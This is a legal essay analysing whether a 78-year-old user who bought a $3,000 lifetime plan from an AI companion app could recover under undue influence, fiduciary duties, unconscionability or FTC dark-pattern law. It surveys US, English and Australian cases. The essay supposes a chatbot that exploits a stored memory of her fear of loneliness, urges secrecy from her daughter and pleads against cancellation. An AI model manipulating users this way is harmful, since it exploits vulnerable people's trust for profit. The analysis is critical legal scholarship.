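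TeachPrivacy's *AI companies should have information fiduciary duties* credits the idea of applying such duties to technology companies to the late Ian Kerr, who wrote in 2001 that some relationships between online services and their users had every element of a fiduciary relationship. Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain later proposed treating digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" that owe users loyalty, care and confidentiality. According to William Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, their proposal shaped academic debate but never took hold in law. He thinks platforms were the wrong target because they had no defined purpose, and users did not meaningfully delegate anything to them or become vulnerable by trusting them. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and these systems cultivate the purpose, delegation and vulnerability through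 trust that platforms lacked.

Ayres and Balkin would hold a company to the highest standard of care when its AI performs a fiduciary's functions. Marks objects that they assume such cases exist without explaining how to recognize one. He would look at how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. What the system says in conversation is the new factor, because its words can create duties for the company that deploys it. If Ruth's chatbot told her for months that it was looking out for her and that she could bring it her money worries, those statements would count even though no employee wrote them.

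The duties Marks has in mind cover only what the system undertook to do, so a chatbot that helps Ruth with household bills would not owe her a lawyer's duties. Within that scope, loyalty would forbid self-dealing, kickbacks and exploiting emotional reliance. The warning about forgetting looks like a clear example of exploiting that reliance.

Lange reaches a similar position through a different argument. He accepts that control over someone's interests is not enough to make a company a fiduciary, since employers have such control over their employees and are not their fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act for the user, and the user must reasonably rely on that undertaking. He thinks a company can give it through design, by building a system that shows constant concern for the user and invites her to depend on it. The undertaking is stronger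 the more sensitive the system's purpose, the more the user discloses and the longer the company means the relationship to last. A companion app that remembers six months of conversation ranks high on all three.

Marks argues that courts can start recognizing a fiduciary duty now, because common-law judges already decide from the facts whether an unfamiliar relationship is fiduciary. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) correctly states, however, that conversational AI currently owes its users no such duty. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Ella Genasci Smith, Victor Wu and Jennifer King proposed a fiduciary duty for developers and deployers in a Stanford policy brief in August 2026. Ruth's lawyer could plead the duty alongside undue influence, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

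Huntington draws on family law instead. She argues that the law already intervenes in close relationships, partly to correct imbalances of power, and requires therapists to have expertise and a licence. Lawmakers could apply those lessons to AI companions, for instance by requiring that users can leave easily. She does not want the law to treat chatbots as spouses, and that comparison would weaken Ruth's claim of undue influence. English courts do not presume influence between husband and wife, so Ruth would do better to compare her chatbot to an adviser.

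### How far this reasoning should go

Most people use a chatbot for something like a recipe or a refund, and they deal with the company at arm's length, meaning that each side looks after its own interests. Eric Tjong Tjin Tai observes in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design* that contract law allows sellers to influence customers through presentation and sales skill, up to the point of abusive practices. Dark patterns raised the same problem. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz called undue influence the most promising existing framework for curbing them, but conceded that this use would extend the doctrine. Hila Keren, reviewing their article for Jotwell in 2022, wrote that the main obstacle was the requirement of a special relationship, since dark patterns operate between strangers. She wanted courts to relax that requirement. They would not have to relax it as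 much for Ruth, because six months of daily conversation is not a dealing between strangers. The arm's-length objection defeats most possible claims against chatbots, but not hers.

A company could also write in its terms of service that users should not rely on the chatbot. Marks thinks standard terms should not be able to disclaim a fiduciary duty, and Lange says that fiduciary law typically holds people to an undertaking even where their contract disavows it. A claim of undue influence depends on whether Ruth in fact trusted the chatbot. A disclaimer she accepted when she signed up is weak evidence that she did not, compared with half a year of conversation, particularly if the chatbot kept inviting her to confide in it. A clear reminder just before she paid would be much better evidence for the company.

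Ruth knows she is talking to a machine, but knowing this does not stop people from becoming attached. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the first chatbot in 1966, was shocked at how strongly ordinary people reacted to a simple program. Columbia University describes an experiment by Sandra Matz in which people who knew AI had written a message were just as likely to be persuaded by it.

A better version of the objection relies on the American Restatement, where the test is whether the relationship *justified* Ruth in assuming that the persuader would not act against her welfare. Someone who knows that a company sells the chatbot's services might not be justified in assuming that. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) draws the relevant distinction between trusting someone and that person deserving the trust. To answer the objection, Ruth would need evidence from the transcript. If the chatbot presented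 itself as being on her side, the company would have a weak argument that she should have known better.

The worry about breadth is harder to answer. Lange accepts that a general-purpose assistant can meet his test if someone uses it for months, customizes it and gives it personal information. About half of American adults use chatbots, and many users turn to them for emotional support, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). A duty to all of them could make companies cautious about features that people value. New York's Office for the Aging gives free AI companions to older adults, and Huntington notes that users have reported good experiences. Lange replies that the duties are lighter for a productivity tool than for a companion. That helps, but a company still can't be sure which users it has duties to or how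 demanding those duties are.

This worry applies much less to undue influence, because the presumption arises only if the transaction calls for explanation. But the same limit means undue influence misses small-scale manipulation. A company could probably avoid the doctrine by selling Ruth a $15 extra every week instead of a $3,000 plan. Faraoni objects that the doctrine cannot protect people from being manipulated into modest everyday purchases, and he proposes a new ground of invalidity for contracts that result from AI manipulation. His later article, *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026), again looks for a solution for England and Wales, where the European Union's ban on manipulative AI does not apply.

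### Ruth's purchase and the two variants

The table applies the *Etridge* test and the *Odorizzi* signs to Ruth, to the student who receives the same pitch as everyone else, and to Ruth again when the chatbot gives her only accurate reasons. It assumes the student uses the app casually.

| Element | Ruth, original pitch | Student, standard pitch | Ruth, accurate reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and confidence (*Etridge*) | Doubtful, but strong if she took its advice | Probably missing | Same as the original |
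| Transaction that calls for explanation (*Etridge*) | Probably met, unless she is rich | Doubtful | Same as the original |
| Evidence that she decided freely (the company's answer under *Etridge*) | Missing | Not needed unless the presumption arises | Doubtful; depends on what it explained and whether she asked her daughter |
| Undue susceptibility (*Odorizzi*) | Probably met | Missing | Probably met |
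| Unusual time; unusual place | Both missing | Both missing | Both missing |
| Insistence on finishing at once | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Dwelling on the consequences of delay | Met by the warning about forgetting | Met | Missing |
| Several persuaders | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| No outside adviser | Met | Met | Met, unless she consults her daughter |
| Told there is no time for advice | Doubtful; it urged secrecy, not haste | Doubtful | Missing |

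The *Odorizzi* signs fit in-person pressure better than pressure from an app. Two of them, multiple persuaders and an unusual place, rarely apply to a chatbot, which can wear a customer down alone and wherever she uses her phone. A court could treat the signs as examples and ask what made the pressure excessive. A warning aimed at Ruth's known fear should then count for more than it does in the table. If the judge simply counted signs, Ruth would probably lose on undue influence.

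The student has a weak claim under either test. At 22, she would recover the cost of the plan before she turned 39, if the app lasted that long. If Ruth had received the same standard pitch, her claim under *Etridge* would be almost as strong as it is with the tailored one, because she would still be a 78-year-old who relied on the chatbot and paid for 200 months in advance. Tailoring helps her as evidence, although undue influence does not require it. A memory entry about her fear of being alone, followed by a warning that played on that fear, makes it harder to call the pressure accidental.

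When the chatbot gives only accurate reasons, there is no excessive pressure, so a claim under *Odorizzi* should fail. A claim of presumed undue influence is more likely to succeed. If Ruth relied on the chatbot's advice and the price calls for explanation, the company has to show that she decided freely, and a pitch that never mentioned the 200 months would make that difficult. Osborn also told Pritler nothing false, but did not tell him how much he was giving away.

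## Unconscionable bargains and the company's knowledge of a weakness

Undue influence offers the student little help because she has no particular reason to trust the app. Unconscionability may suit her better because it does not require a relationship of trust. In the United States, the claimant usually has to show both one-sided terms and unfair bargaining. In Australia, the main issue is whether the stronger party knowingly exploited a serious weakness, which is hard to prove when only a model processed the evidence of that weakness.

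### The American test

Ora Lee Williams bought about $1,800 worth of goods on instalments from a furniture store over five years. She owed just over $150 when she bought a $500 stereo, and she stopped paying a few months later. An obscure contract clause made everything she had bought security for each later purchase, so the store seized it all, including things she had largely paid off. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965), a federal appeals court held that judges could refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, and sent the case back to decide whether hers was unconscionable. Russell (2019) retells the case in *Unconscionability's Greatly Exaggerated Death* and notes that the court's definition of unconscionability still dominates American law.

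Under that definition, a bargain is unconscionable if one party lacked a meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. Lawyers call the flaw in the bargaining procedural unconscionability and the flaw in the terms substantive unconscionability. Arthur Leff, who coined both labels, also called them "bargaining naughtiness" and "evils in the resulting contract".

Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that states adopt into their own law, lets a judge refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, drop the offending clause, or limit its effect. The judge considers the contract as it stood when the parties made it. The section doesn't define "unconscionable", and Leff complained that a reader learns only that the word is pejorative. The section is in the part of the code on sales of goods, but courts have also applied it to leases, insurance and software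 contracts, so they could probably apply it to an app subscription.

Many courts weigh unfair bargaining and harsh terms on a sliding scale, as *Odorizzi* did with susceptibility and pressure. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) gives the Californian example of *Carboni v. Arrospide*, in which a borrower who could not get a loan elsewhere agreed to pay 200% interest on $99,000. Because the rate was ten times the standard one, the court thought only slight evidence of unfair bargaining was needed.

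For *Upgrading Unconscionability*, Boliek (2022) read and coded 814 decisions and found a small but significant number in which claimants used unconscionability to defeat terms other than arbitration clauses.

### Why the doctrine reaches terms more easily than sales talk

In 2024 the American Law Institute published a Restatement of consumer contract law. In *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, the law professors who drafted it, Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, say that a judge assessing procedural unconscionability should ask whether a term affects the decisions of a substantial number of buyers. Someone choosing a gym membership usually notices that the cheap option comes with a fee for leaving early, so competition between gyms should keep the fee in check. Courts need to police the arbitration clause because hardly anyone thinks about it.

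The price was the one term Ruth certainly noticed, so on this approach a court would be inclined to leave the $3,000 to the market and examine the fine print. Suppose the fine print says that "lifetime" means the lifetime of the service, and that the company owes no refund if it closes the app. That clause would be a good candidate for striking out, but doing so would help Ruth only if the app closed, and she would still have paid for 200 months.

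The drafters treat misleading pitches separately, as deception, which includes hiding the total cost through selective presentation and failing to correct a mistaken expectation that the company has reason to know about. If the warning about forgetting was false, Ruth's lawyer should start with deception. If it was true, it deceived nobody, and it isn't a term of the contract. But Bar-Gill and colleagues count "subtle influences to agree" among the tactics that create an imbalance between the parties, so a judge could still treat the warning as procedural unconscionability. Ruth would also need to show that the bargain itself was one-sided.

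### Should the test fit the individual customer?

Whether Ruth's bargain was one-sided depends on whether the judge looks at its effect on her or on a typical customer. Russell noticed that courts had never squarely decided which to use, and he found two recent loan cases in which the courts differed on the question.

In *B & B Investment Group* (2014), the New Mexico Supreme Court held that the loans were a "low-value product" and refused to consider what borrowers used them for. In *James v. National Financial* (2016), a Delaware court was willing to consider that an expensive loan might make sense for a particular borrower, for example to avoid a bigger fee elsewhere, but the lender still lost. Its expert described people who would repay quickly, which had little to do with a twelve-month, interest-only loan, and then admitted that the price looked "kind of shocking".

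Russell thinks courts should fit the test to the individual buyer. Sellers already vary prices and offers by customer, and judges are used to finding facts about individuals. The substantive half of the test would then resemble the suitability rule for stockbrokers, who need a reasonable basis for thinking an investment suits the client. A seller could defend a generally bad product by showing it suited this buyer, and a buyer could challenge a generally decent one that plainly did not suit her.

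A company's profile of a customer would become evidence. Russell argues that a merchant who has judged how well a contract fits a customer should expect the court to examine that judgment. If the stored memory about Ruth includes her age, the company had enough information to see that the plan was a poor fit. If it doesn't, the company might say that its software mistook her for a much younger woman, which Zaman and Garimella's results make believable. Russell would also ask what the merchant *should* have known, and a company that stores someone's fear of being alone would struggle to argue that it had no reason to find out her age.

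If Ruth uses the app for ten years, the monthly plan would cost her $1,800, and she has paid 1.7 times that. If she uses it for five, the monthly plan would cost $900, and she has paid 3.3 times that. The comments to the Uniform Consumer Credit Code, another model statute, give the example of a salesman who sold cookware to a housewife at home for $375 when local stores sold a comparable set on credit for $125 or less, which is at least three times the price. So Ruth's bargain looks unconscionable over five years and merely poor over ten. A typical customer of 30 or 40 might pay less than on the monthly plan, and a court that judged the plan by its effect on typical customers would probably enforce it.

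A serious objection to individual tailoring is that judges who describe a customer's schooling, illnesses and family troubles can seem to be saying that people like her cannot manage their own affairs. Russell shares that worry, so he concentrates on the merchant's conduct. He borrows from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argues that a court that refuses to enforce an exploitative contract may be declining to help the exploiter collect rather than overruling the customer's choice. That argument works well against a company that knew what it was doing, but it helps Ruth less if the company can show that it did not know.

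Russell also makes an exception that could hurt Ruth's case. He would not tailor the procedural half of the test if a merchant proves that competition constrained the deal and that it gave all its customers the same bargain. The company charged everyone $3,000 and personalized only the pitch. But price competition does little for a customer whom the seller has frightened out of comparing prices, so the company should have to show that the pitch was standard too.

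### State laws against unconscionable acts

Some consumer statutes cover the seller's conduct directly. New Mexico's statute forbids a practice that takes advantage of a person's lack of "knowledge, ability, experience or capacity" to a grossly unfair degree. It separately forbids a gross disparity between what someone pays and what they receive, so a claimant need not prove both. Under the Uniform Consumer Credit Code, which states have adopted unevenly, a court can refuse to enforce a credit agreement that a lender obtained through unconscionable conduct, even if the terms are unobjectionable.

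These statutes fit a chatbot's pitch better than section 2-302 does, and states have begun to plead unconscionable acts in lawsuits against chatbot companies. But Ruth can read a price and divide it by 15, so the company would deny that it exploited any lack of knowledge or ability. Her lawyer would still have to persuade the court that loneliness and dependence on the chatbot reduced her capacity to judge the offer.

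### Special disadvantage in Australia

Australian courts have already accepted that kind of argument. The leading case is *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), where Justice Mason defined a special disadvantage as a condition that seriously affects someone's ability to judge their own best interests. He used the word "special" to exclude ordinary differences in bargaining power. The stronger party must also have known of the condition, or had reason to know of it, and taken advantage of it. Once the claimant proves this, the stronger party has to show that the deal was "fair, just and reasonable".

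Emotional dependence can count as a special disadvantage. Cheong and Zou cite *Louth v Diprose* (1992) and *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) as cases in which the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, extended the concept to emotionally dependent people. Ruth would have a respectable argument that she was at a special disadvantage, based on six months of daily conversation, her fear of being alone and the warning that the companion might forget her.

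Knowledge is the harder element. In *Amadio*, Justice Mason thought it enough that the stronger party knew facts that would suggest the disadvantage to any reasonable person. Thirty years later, in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne*, a gambler's claim against a casino, the High Court held that the disadvantage must be "sufficiently evident" to the stronger party. Deliberately ignoring the obvious still counts as knowledge, but merely having reason to inquire does not. The court also required the stronger party to have "a predatory state of mind". Several scholars have criticized that requirement, and the High Court has neither endorsed nor explained it since.

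Ruth's claim would be no easier under English law. The stronger party must have exploited a serious disadvantage in a morally culpable way, and the terms must be "overreaching and oppressive". The second requirement would be hard to meet for a plan that costs 1.7 times the alternative.

Some Australian judges have suggested that keeping a benefit can be unconscionable even if obtaining it was not. This could matter a good deal for AI. If Ruth's daughter found the conversation and sent it to the company, someone there would know what had happened. If the company still refused a refund, it could no longer say that only the model had this information. Some scholars reject this extension because they think the exploitation must occur when the parties make the contract.

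### Who knew, if only the model processed it?

The model retrieved the memory entry about Ruth's fear of being alone and wrote the warning, and no employee read the entry. Courts and scholars have offered three ways to decide what a company knew or intended when its software conducted the transaction.

**The programmer's knowledge.** In *Quoine v B2C2*, both companies traded cryptocurrency by software. Quoine, which ran the exchange, had failed to update some critical systems, and the exchange ran short of orders. B2C2's program then sold ether for bitcoin in 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had unconscionably taken advantage of their mistake.

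The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the software until the program made the contract. B2C2's programmer had included the extreme price mainly to protect the company against unexpected events, and he learned of the exchange's failure only after the trades. The majority therefore upheld the trades.

The decision helps Ruth more than its result suggests. The judges said a programmer does not need to foresee the particular mistake, provided he contemplated that kind of mistake, or ought to have, and designed the software to exploit it. They would also count what the people running the software learned later, if those people left it running to profit from the problem. By analogy, it would be enough that the chatbot company's staff expected the model to play on lonely customers' fears and designed it to do so, or saw it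 doing so in the logs and carried on, even if none of them knew about Ruth.

But the court was dealing with a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. An instruction to raise sales does not determine what a language model will say to a widow. If only the programmer's state of mind counts, a company is safer the less it specifies, since nobody can have planned a tactic that the model generated without being told to. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, asked instead what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood in the circumstances. A judge who took his approach in Ruth's case would imagine a human salesman who had read the memory entry before making the pitch and so knew about her weakness.

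Bant (2025) argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that a company's systems, policies and practices reveal its state of mind, an idea she calls "Systems Intentionality". In a piece for ANZSOG, she compares a system to a recipe. Anyone who watches a person follow a cake recipe can tell that the person means to bake a cake. In the same way, a court could infer the purpose of a company's sales process from how the company set it up, without having to identify a guilty employee.

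A judge who accepted Bant's theory could infer from the stored memories and the instruction to raise sales that Ruth's company meant to use customers' feelings to sell to them. The judge would not have to infer this, because a companion app also needs a memory to work as a companion. Ruth would want evidence about the sales side, such as whether the model retrieved sensitive entries when it was about to offer an upgrade, or whether the company tested pitches on lonely users and kept the ones that sold.

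Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids unconscionable conduct by businesses, including a "system of conduct or pattern of behaviour", whether or not anyone identifies a particular victim. In the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the defendant was a private college that sold online courses under a government loan scheme. The government paid the fees, and any student still enrolled on a certain date owed the government the money.

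In September 2015 the college removed two controls it had used to deal with misconduct by its course advisers and to stop unsuitable students from staying enrolled past that date. According to the ACCC, the consumer regulator that brought the case, it did so to get additional government funding (*High Court dismisses Captain Cook College's appeal against systemic unconscionable conduct finding*). The High Court upheld the finding of unconscionable conduct, although there was no evidence that the managers wanted students to come to harm (Ashurst, *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*). An executive, Blake Wills, was also liable because he was knowingly concerned in what the college did.

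Two of the judges relied on reasoning close to Bant's. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. The college had dismantled controls that limited exploitation, and Justice Gordon inferred from this that it meant to profit from that exploitation. Justice Edelman explained that a court can find such a system from a pattern of behaviour or from direct evidence of its internal structure. Bant notes that neither judge confined the reasoning to this statute, so it might one day help a claimant prove knowledge under *Amadio* too.

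### Cheong and Zou's proposal

Cheong and Zou want courts to use the system-of-conduct approach for contracts that algorithms make. One of their examples is an algorithm that routinely gives poorer customers worse terms because its data suggest that they will pay more or complain less. Even if no executive intended this, they think a court could find the whole system unconscionable if the company recognized the risk and removed the safeguards against it, or never installed any.

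The words "or never installed any" go further than the case. The college knew what its controls were for because it had used them, and its decision to drop them was good evidence of what it wanted. A company that never had a safeguard may have been greedy or may not have thought about the problem. Ruth's case would be close to *Productivity Partners* if her company had once banned the model from using customers' fears in sales talk and lifted the ban when sales fell. Otherwise, she would need other proof that the company recognized the risk, such as complaints or its own test results. Published research on companion apps would help, since it makes the risk hard to overlook.

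Cheong and Zou also propose changing the *Amadio* doctrine so that customers who deal with an opaque machine-learning system may be at a special disadvantage simply because they cannot understand or challenge it. That seems too broad. Almost nobody can explain how a language model produces its replies, so almost every user would qualify, and Justice Mason's word "special" would exclude almost no one. Their better suggestion is that a court should ask whether the company ought to have known that its system would impair the judgment of a *class* of users. Any companion company knows, for example, that its users include a class of lonely people who talk to a companion every day.

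This flexibility makes results hard to predict. *Birds and unconscionability* (barnoldlaw, 2024) quotes Justice Edelman on the complaint that "unconscionable" is about as useful to a lawyer as "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist. He mentioned a case in which three High Court judges, in the minority, condemned a trader who sold goods on credit, at up to three times market value, to Aboriginal customers who could not read or do sums.

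### What Ruth could prove

In the United States, Ruth has good evidence of unfair bargaining but doubtful evidence of unfair terms. The pitch played on a known fear and steered her away from her daughter. On a sliding scale, that should reduce how unfair the price has to be for her to win, but she would still need the court to judge the price against her own likely use of the app. A court that looked at the typical customer would probably enforce the contract. The student would probably lose in either court, because at 22 she could get her money's worth.

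Australian courts put less weight on the price and more on the memory entry. If the judge treats what the system stored as the company's knowledge, the entry and the warning together are strong evidence of exploitation. A judge who required proof that a person had a predatory state of mind would reject the claim unless someone at the company had read the conversations.

If every customer got the same pitch, Ruth's claim under *Amadio* would be weaker, because the words would no longer be evidence that anyone had singled out her weakness. A regulator's claim under section 21 would be easier to prove, because the regulator could show the judge one script and argue that the company sent it to thousands of people, many of them lonely. With personalized pitches, each customer reads something different, so the regulator would have to prove how the system worked from its instructions, its memory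 design and any safeguards the company considered.

Even if a regulator wins, Ruth might not get her money back. According to Sprintlaw, an appeal court in the college case upheld the finding about the system but decided the college had not acted unconscionably towards four of the individual students. Ruth might have to prove what happened in her own case.

If the chatbot gave only accurate reasons, both the American and the Australian claim would probably fail. The American court would find little wrong with the bargaining, and would find the price poor but not shocking. The Australian court might accept that Ruth was at a special disadvantage and still find that nobody had exploited it. She would then have a better claim under the doctrine of presumed undue influence.

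## Dark-pattern enforcement in the United States

So far Ruth has had to bring her own claim and prove facts about her own purchase. A regulator can sue over a company's sales practice as a whole and seek refunds for everyone it affected. In the United States this is often the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in section 5 of the FTC Act. Ruth cannot sue under section 5 herself, so she would have to complain to the FTC and hope it took up the case.

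### Deception, unfairness and subscriptions

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) summarizes the test. The company must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably in the circumstances. What it said, omitted or did must also be material, meaning likely to affect the customer's decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone, which makes deception easier to prove when a language model wrote the words. If a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. A pitch aimed at lonely people in their seventies could therefore be deceptive even if it would not mislead most 30-year-olds.

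A practice can be unfair even if every word was true. Under the test that the FTC (1980) set out and Congress later put into the statute, the practice must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The injury is usually financial, since emotional harm does not ordinarily count, but a small loss to each of many people can be substantial. The FTC could therefore act against a company that sold every lonely user a $15 extra each week, even though the doctrine of undue influence would probably not cover those sales.

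The test is narrow because of how the FTC used its power over unfairness in the 1970s. According to a speech the agency published, it misused that power by attacking whatever it thought violated public policy, which alarmed Congress. The 1980 statement was partly an attempt to reassure legislators. Even so, its examples of unfair selling include sellers who "exercise undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as promoters of fraudulent cures to cancer patients. That seems to fit Ruth's case well. But a footnote says undue influence in advertising is hard to define, and limits the FTC to "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury.

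The precedent closest to Ruth's case is more than fifty years old and involves a dance studio. According to Quimbee's *In re Arthur Murray Studio of Washington, Inc*, the studio handed out fake prizes, ran a fake dancing test and found out personal facts about prospective students to use against them. It then pressed them to buy lessons costing thousands of dollars. An FTC hearing examiner capped the studio's contracts at $1,500. The 1980 statement cites the later appeal as an example of emotional, high-pressure selling, in which teams of salesmen would not let a customer leave the room until she had signed.

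Time reported that another Arthur Murray school, in Albany, New York, persuaded a widow named Jessie Lee to spend half her life's savings on an $11,800 lifetime membership. An instructor went with her to the bank. The studio case suggests that using what a seller knows about a customer can be part of an unfair practice, but it does not establish that such use is enough by itself, because the studio also lied and physically kept people in the room.

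The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010 covers online sales with a "negative option", in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges, as with subscriptions that renew automatically. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before taking billing information, get express informed consent before charging, and offer a simple way to stop the charges. ROSCA would cover Ruth's $15 monthly subscription if it renews automatically, but not the lifetime plan, which she paid for once.

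### Amazon Prime

The largest dark-pattern case is about Prime, Amazon's paid membership. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that Amazon enrolled millions of people without their consent and deliberately made it hard to cancel. In many cases, the agency said, the button for completing an order did not disclose that it would also start a Prime subscription (B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case*). People who wanted to decline had to click "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

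Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about a long and arduous war (MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules*). Amazon revised the process shortly before the FTC sued, but the agency alleged that problems remained. The FTC also quoted internal documents in which Amazon staff called selling subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

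On September 17, 2025, Judge John Chun decided part of the case without a trial, holding that ROSCA applied to Prime and that Amazon had broken it by collecting billing information before disclosing the terms. Amazon had argued that Prime's terms were "ubiquitous" on its website and in its advertisements. Chun relied on the FTC's images of the checkout pages and wrote that no reasonable jury could find for Amazon on this point, according to Value Added Resource's *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit*.

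Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports two further rulings. Judge Chun held that two of the three executives the FTC had sued would be liable if Amazon was, because they knew of the problems or were recklessly indifferent to them. But he left it to the jury to decide whether cancellation was "simple". Clicking "End Membership" was not enough to cancel, because customers had to confirm their decision three times.

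The trial began on September 22, and three days later, before the jury reached a verdict, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Of that, $1 billion is a civil penalty and $1.5 billion is for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each. Amazon also has to provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the terms during enrolment, and let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up. The settlement lasts ten years (Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*). Neither the company nor the executives admitted guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

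The violation Chun found was that Amazon asked for billing details too early, not that it manipulated customers. The part of the design closest to emotional persuasion was the wording of the decline button, which made refusing Prime sound like refusing a gift. The settlement bans that wording, but Amazon's agreement to stop using it does not establish that it was illegal.

### What the other cases were about

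The table lists the Amazon case and eleven other prominent actions, with the sums the FTC announced. Each date is the settlement date, except for Uber and Genesis Tech, where it is the date the FTC sued.

| Company and date | Alleged conduct | Main legal basis | Sum | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Karma, September 2022 | Told users they were "pre-approved" for credit that many did not get | Section 5 | $3 million | Settlement |
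| Vonage, November 2022 | Obstructed cancellation and charged unexpected fees | Section 5 and ROSCA | $100 million | Settlement |
| Epic Games, December 2022 | Used confusing buttons that led to accidental purchases in Fortnite; locked the accounts of people who disputed charges | Section 5 | $245 million | Settlement |
| Publishers Clearing House, June 2023 | Implied that buying things improved the odds in its sweepstakes; hid shipping costs | Section 5 | $18.5 million | Settlement |
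| Cleo AI, March 2025 | Made false promises about cash advances; obstructed cancellation | Section 5 and ROSCA | $17 million | Settlement |
| Uber, April 2025 | Enrolled people in Uber One without consent, overstated its savings and obstructed cancellation | Section 5 and ROSCA | None by the end of 2025 | Uber contested the case |
| Match, August 2025 | Obscured the terms of a "guarantee"; obstructed cancellation | Section 5 and ROSCA | $14 million | Settlement |
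| Chegg, September 2025 | Obstructed cancellation and kept charging people who had asked to cancel | ROSCA | $7.5 million | Settlement |
| Amazon, September 2025 | Enrolled people in Prime without consent and obstructed cancellation | Section 5 and ROSCA | $2.5 billion | Settlement during trial, after a partial ruling |
| Genesis Tech, June 2026 | Hid subscription terms, charged without authorization and obstructed cancellation | Section 5 and ROSCA | None at filing | Court temporarily halted the business |
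| Hopper, July 2026 | Charged travellers fees without their consent | Section 5 | $35 million | Settlement |
| Doxo, August 2026 | Misled people about fees; ran ads that impersonated billers | Section 5 | $2.1 million | Settlement after a partial ruling |

Eleven of the twelve cases involve hidden terms or fees, unauthorized charges or obstructed cancellation, and seven of those involve obstructed cancellation. The twelfth, Credit Karma, was about a false statement. None rests on persuasion alone or on tailoring a pitch to the individual customer. Most settled before a judge ruled on the law, so they are better evidence of what the FTC will sue over than of what a court would forbid.

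The Genesis Tech case comes closest to personalized persuasion. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes a network of subscription apps, including Wisey, which sold a "personal ADHD Management plan". Users took a quiz, and Wisey told them they had at least low-level ADHD even if they reported no symptoms. The payment page showed a ten-minute countdown. If users hesitated, a pop-up let them spin a wheel that always landed on the largest discount.

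In its complaint, the FTC describes these tactics mainly as background. The section 5 counts concern undisclosed subscription terms and unauthorized charges, and the rest of the case concerns ROSCA. The personalization was also mostly fake. Wisey's courses did not mention ADHD, and one of the fitness apps recommended meat to vegans. The FTC was therefore objecting that these companies had promised to tailor a product and hadn't. It has not yet brought a case like Ruth's, in which the seller actually knows the customer and uses that knowledge.

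### Click-to-cancel and consent to data use

In October 2024 the FTC finalized its click-to-cancel rule, which would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as starting one. A federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, and the FTC restarted the rulemaking in early 2026 (The Next Web's *FTC shuts down $250 million subscription scam network*). ROSCA still requires a simple way to cancel (Revera's *FTC Halts Eight-App Subscription Network*), but it does not specify how simple.

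A companion chatbot can itself be an obstacle to cancelling. Suppose Ruth tries to cancel her monthly subscription in the chat, and the chatbot pleads with her three times before giving her the link. Amazon customers also had to confirm three times that they wanted to cancel, but the FTC's case against Amazon ended without a ruling on whether that was lawful. The FTC would have a stronger argument in Ruth's case, because pleas from a companion put more pressure on her than web pages put on Amazon customers.

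Under privacy laws in several states, including California, Colorado and Connecticut, agreement obtained through dark patterns does not count as consent to use personal data. California defines a dark pattern as a user interface that substantially subverts or impairs a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The company's intent is relevant but not decisive. In March 2025 California's privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500, partly because its website required two steps to refuse advertising cookies but only one to accept them.

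These rules could affect whether the company was allowed to use Ruth's memories to make the sale, though they would not undo her purchase. Colorado generally requires consent to use sensitive data, including data that reveal a mental health condition. Suppose the chatbot had told Ruth in her first week that it could be her friend only if she let the company use everything she told it. If that was a dark pattern, her consent was void. The company might reply that loneliness is not a health condition, which is a fair point. It might also argue that the law covers buttons and menus rather than conversation, but that seems weaker because conversation is most of a chatbot's interface.

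### Why conversations are harder to prove

Wisey's customers all went through much the same screens, so the FTC could attach images of each step to its complaint. Amazon lost part of its case on similar evidence. A judge can look at a fixed screen and decide whether it would mislead a reasonable customer without hearing from any customers. The company may also have measured the effect itself, as Credit Karma did when it ran experiments comparing different wordings. The FTC used the results as evidence that Credit Karma knew "pre-approved" gave people false certainty.

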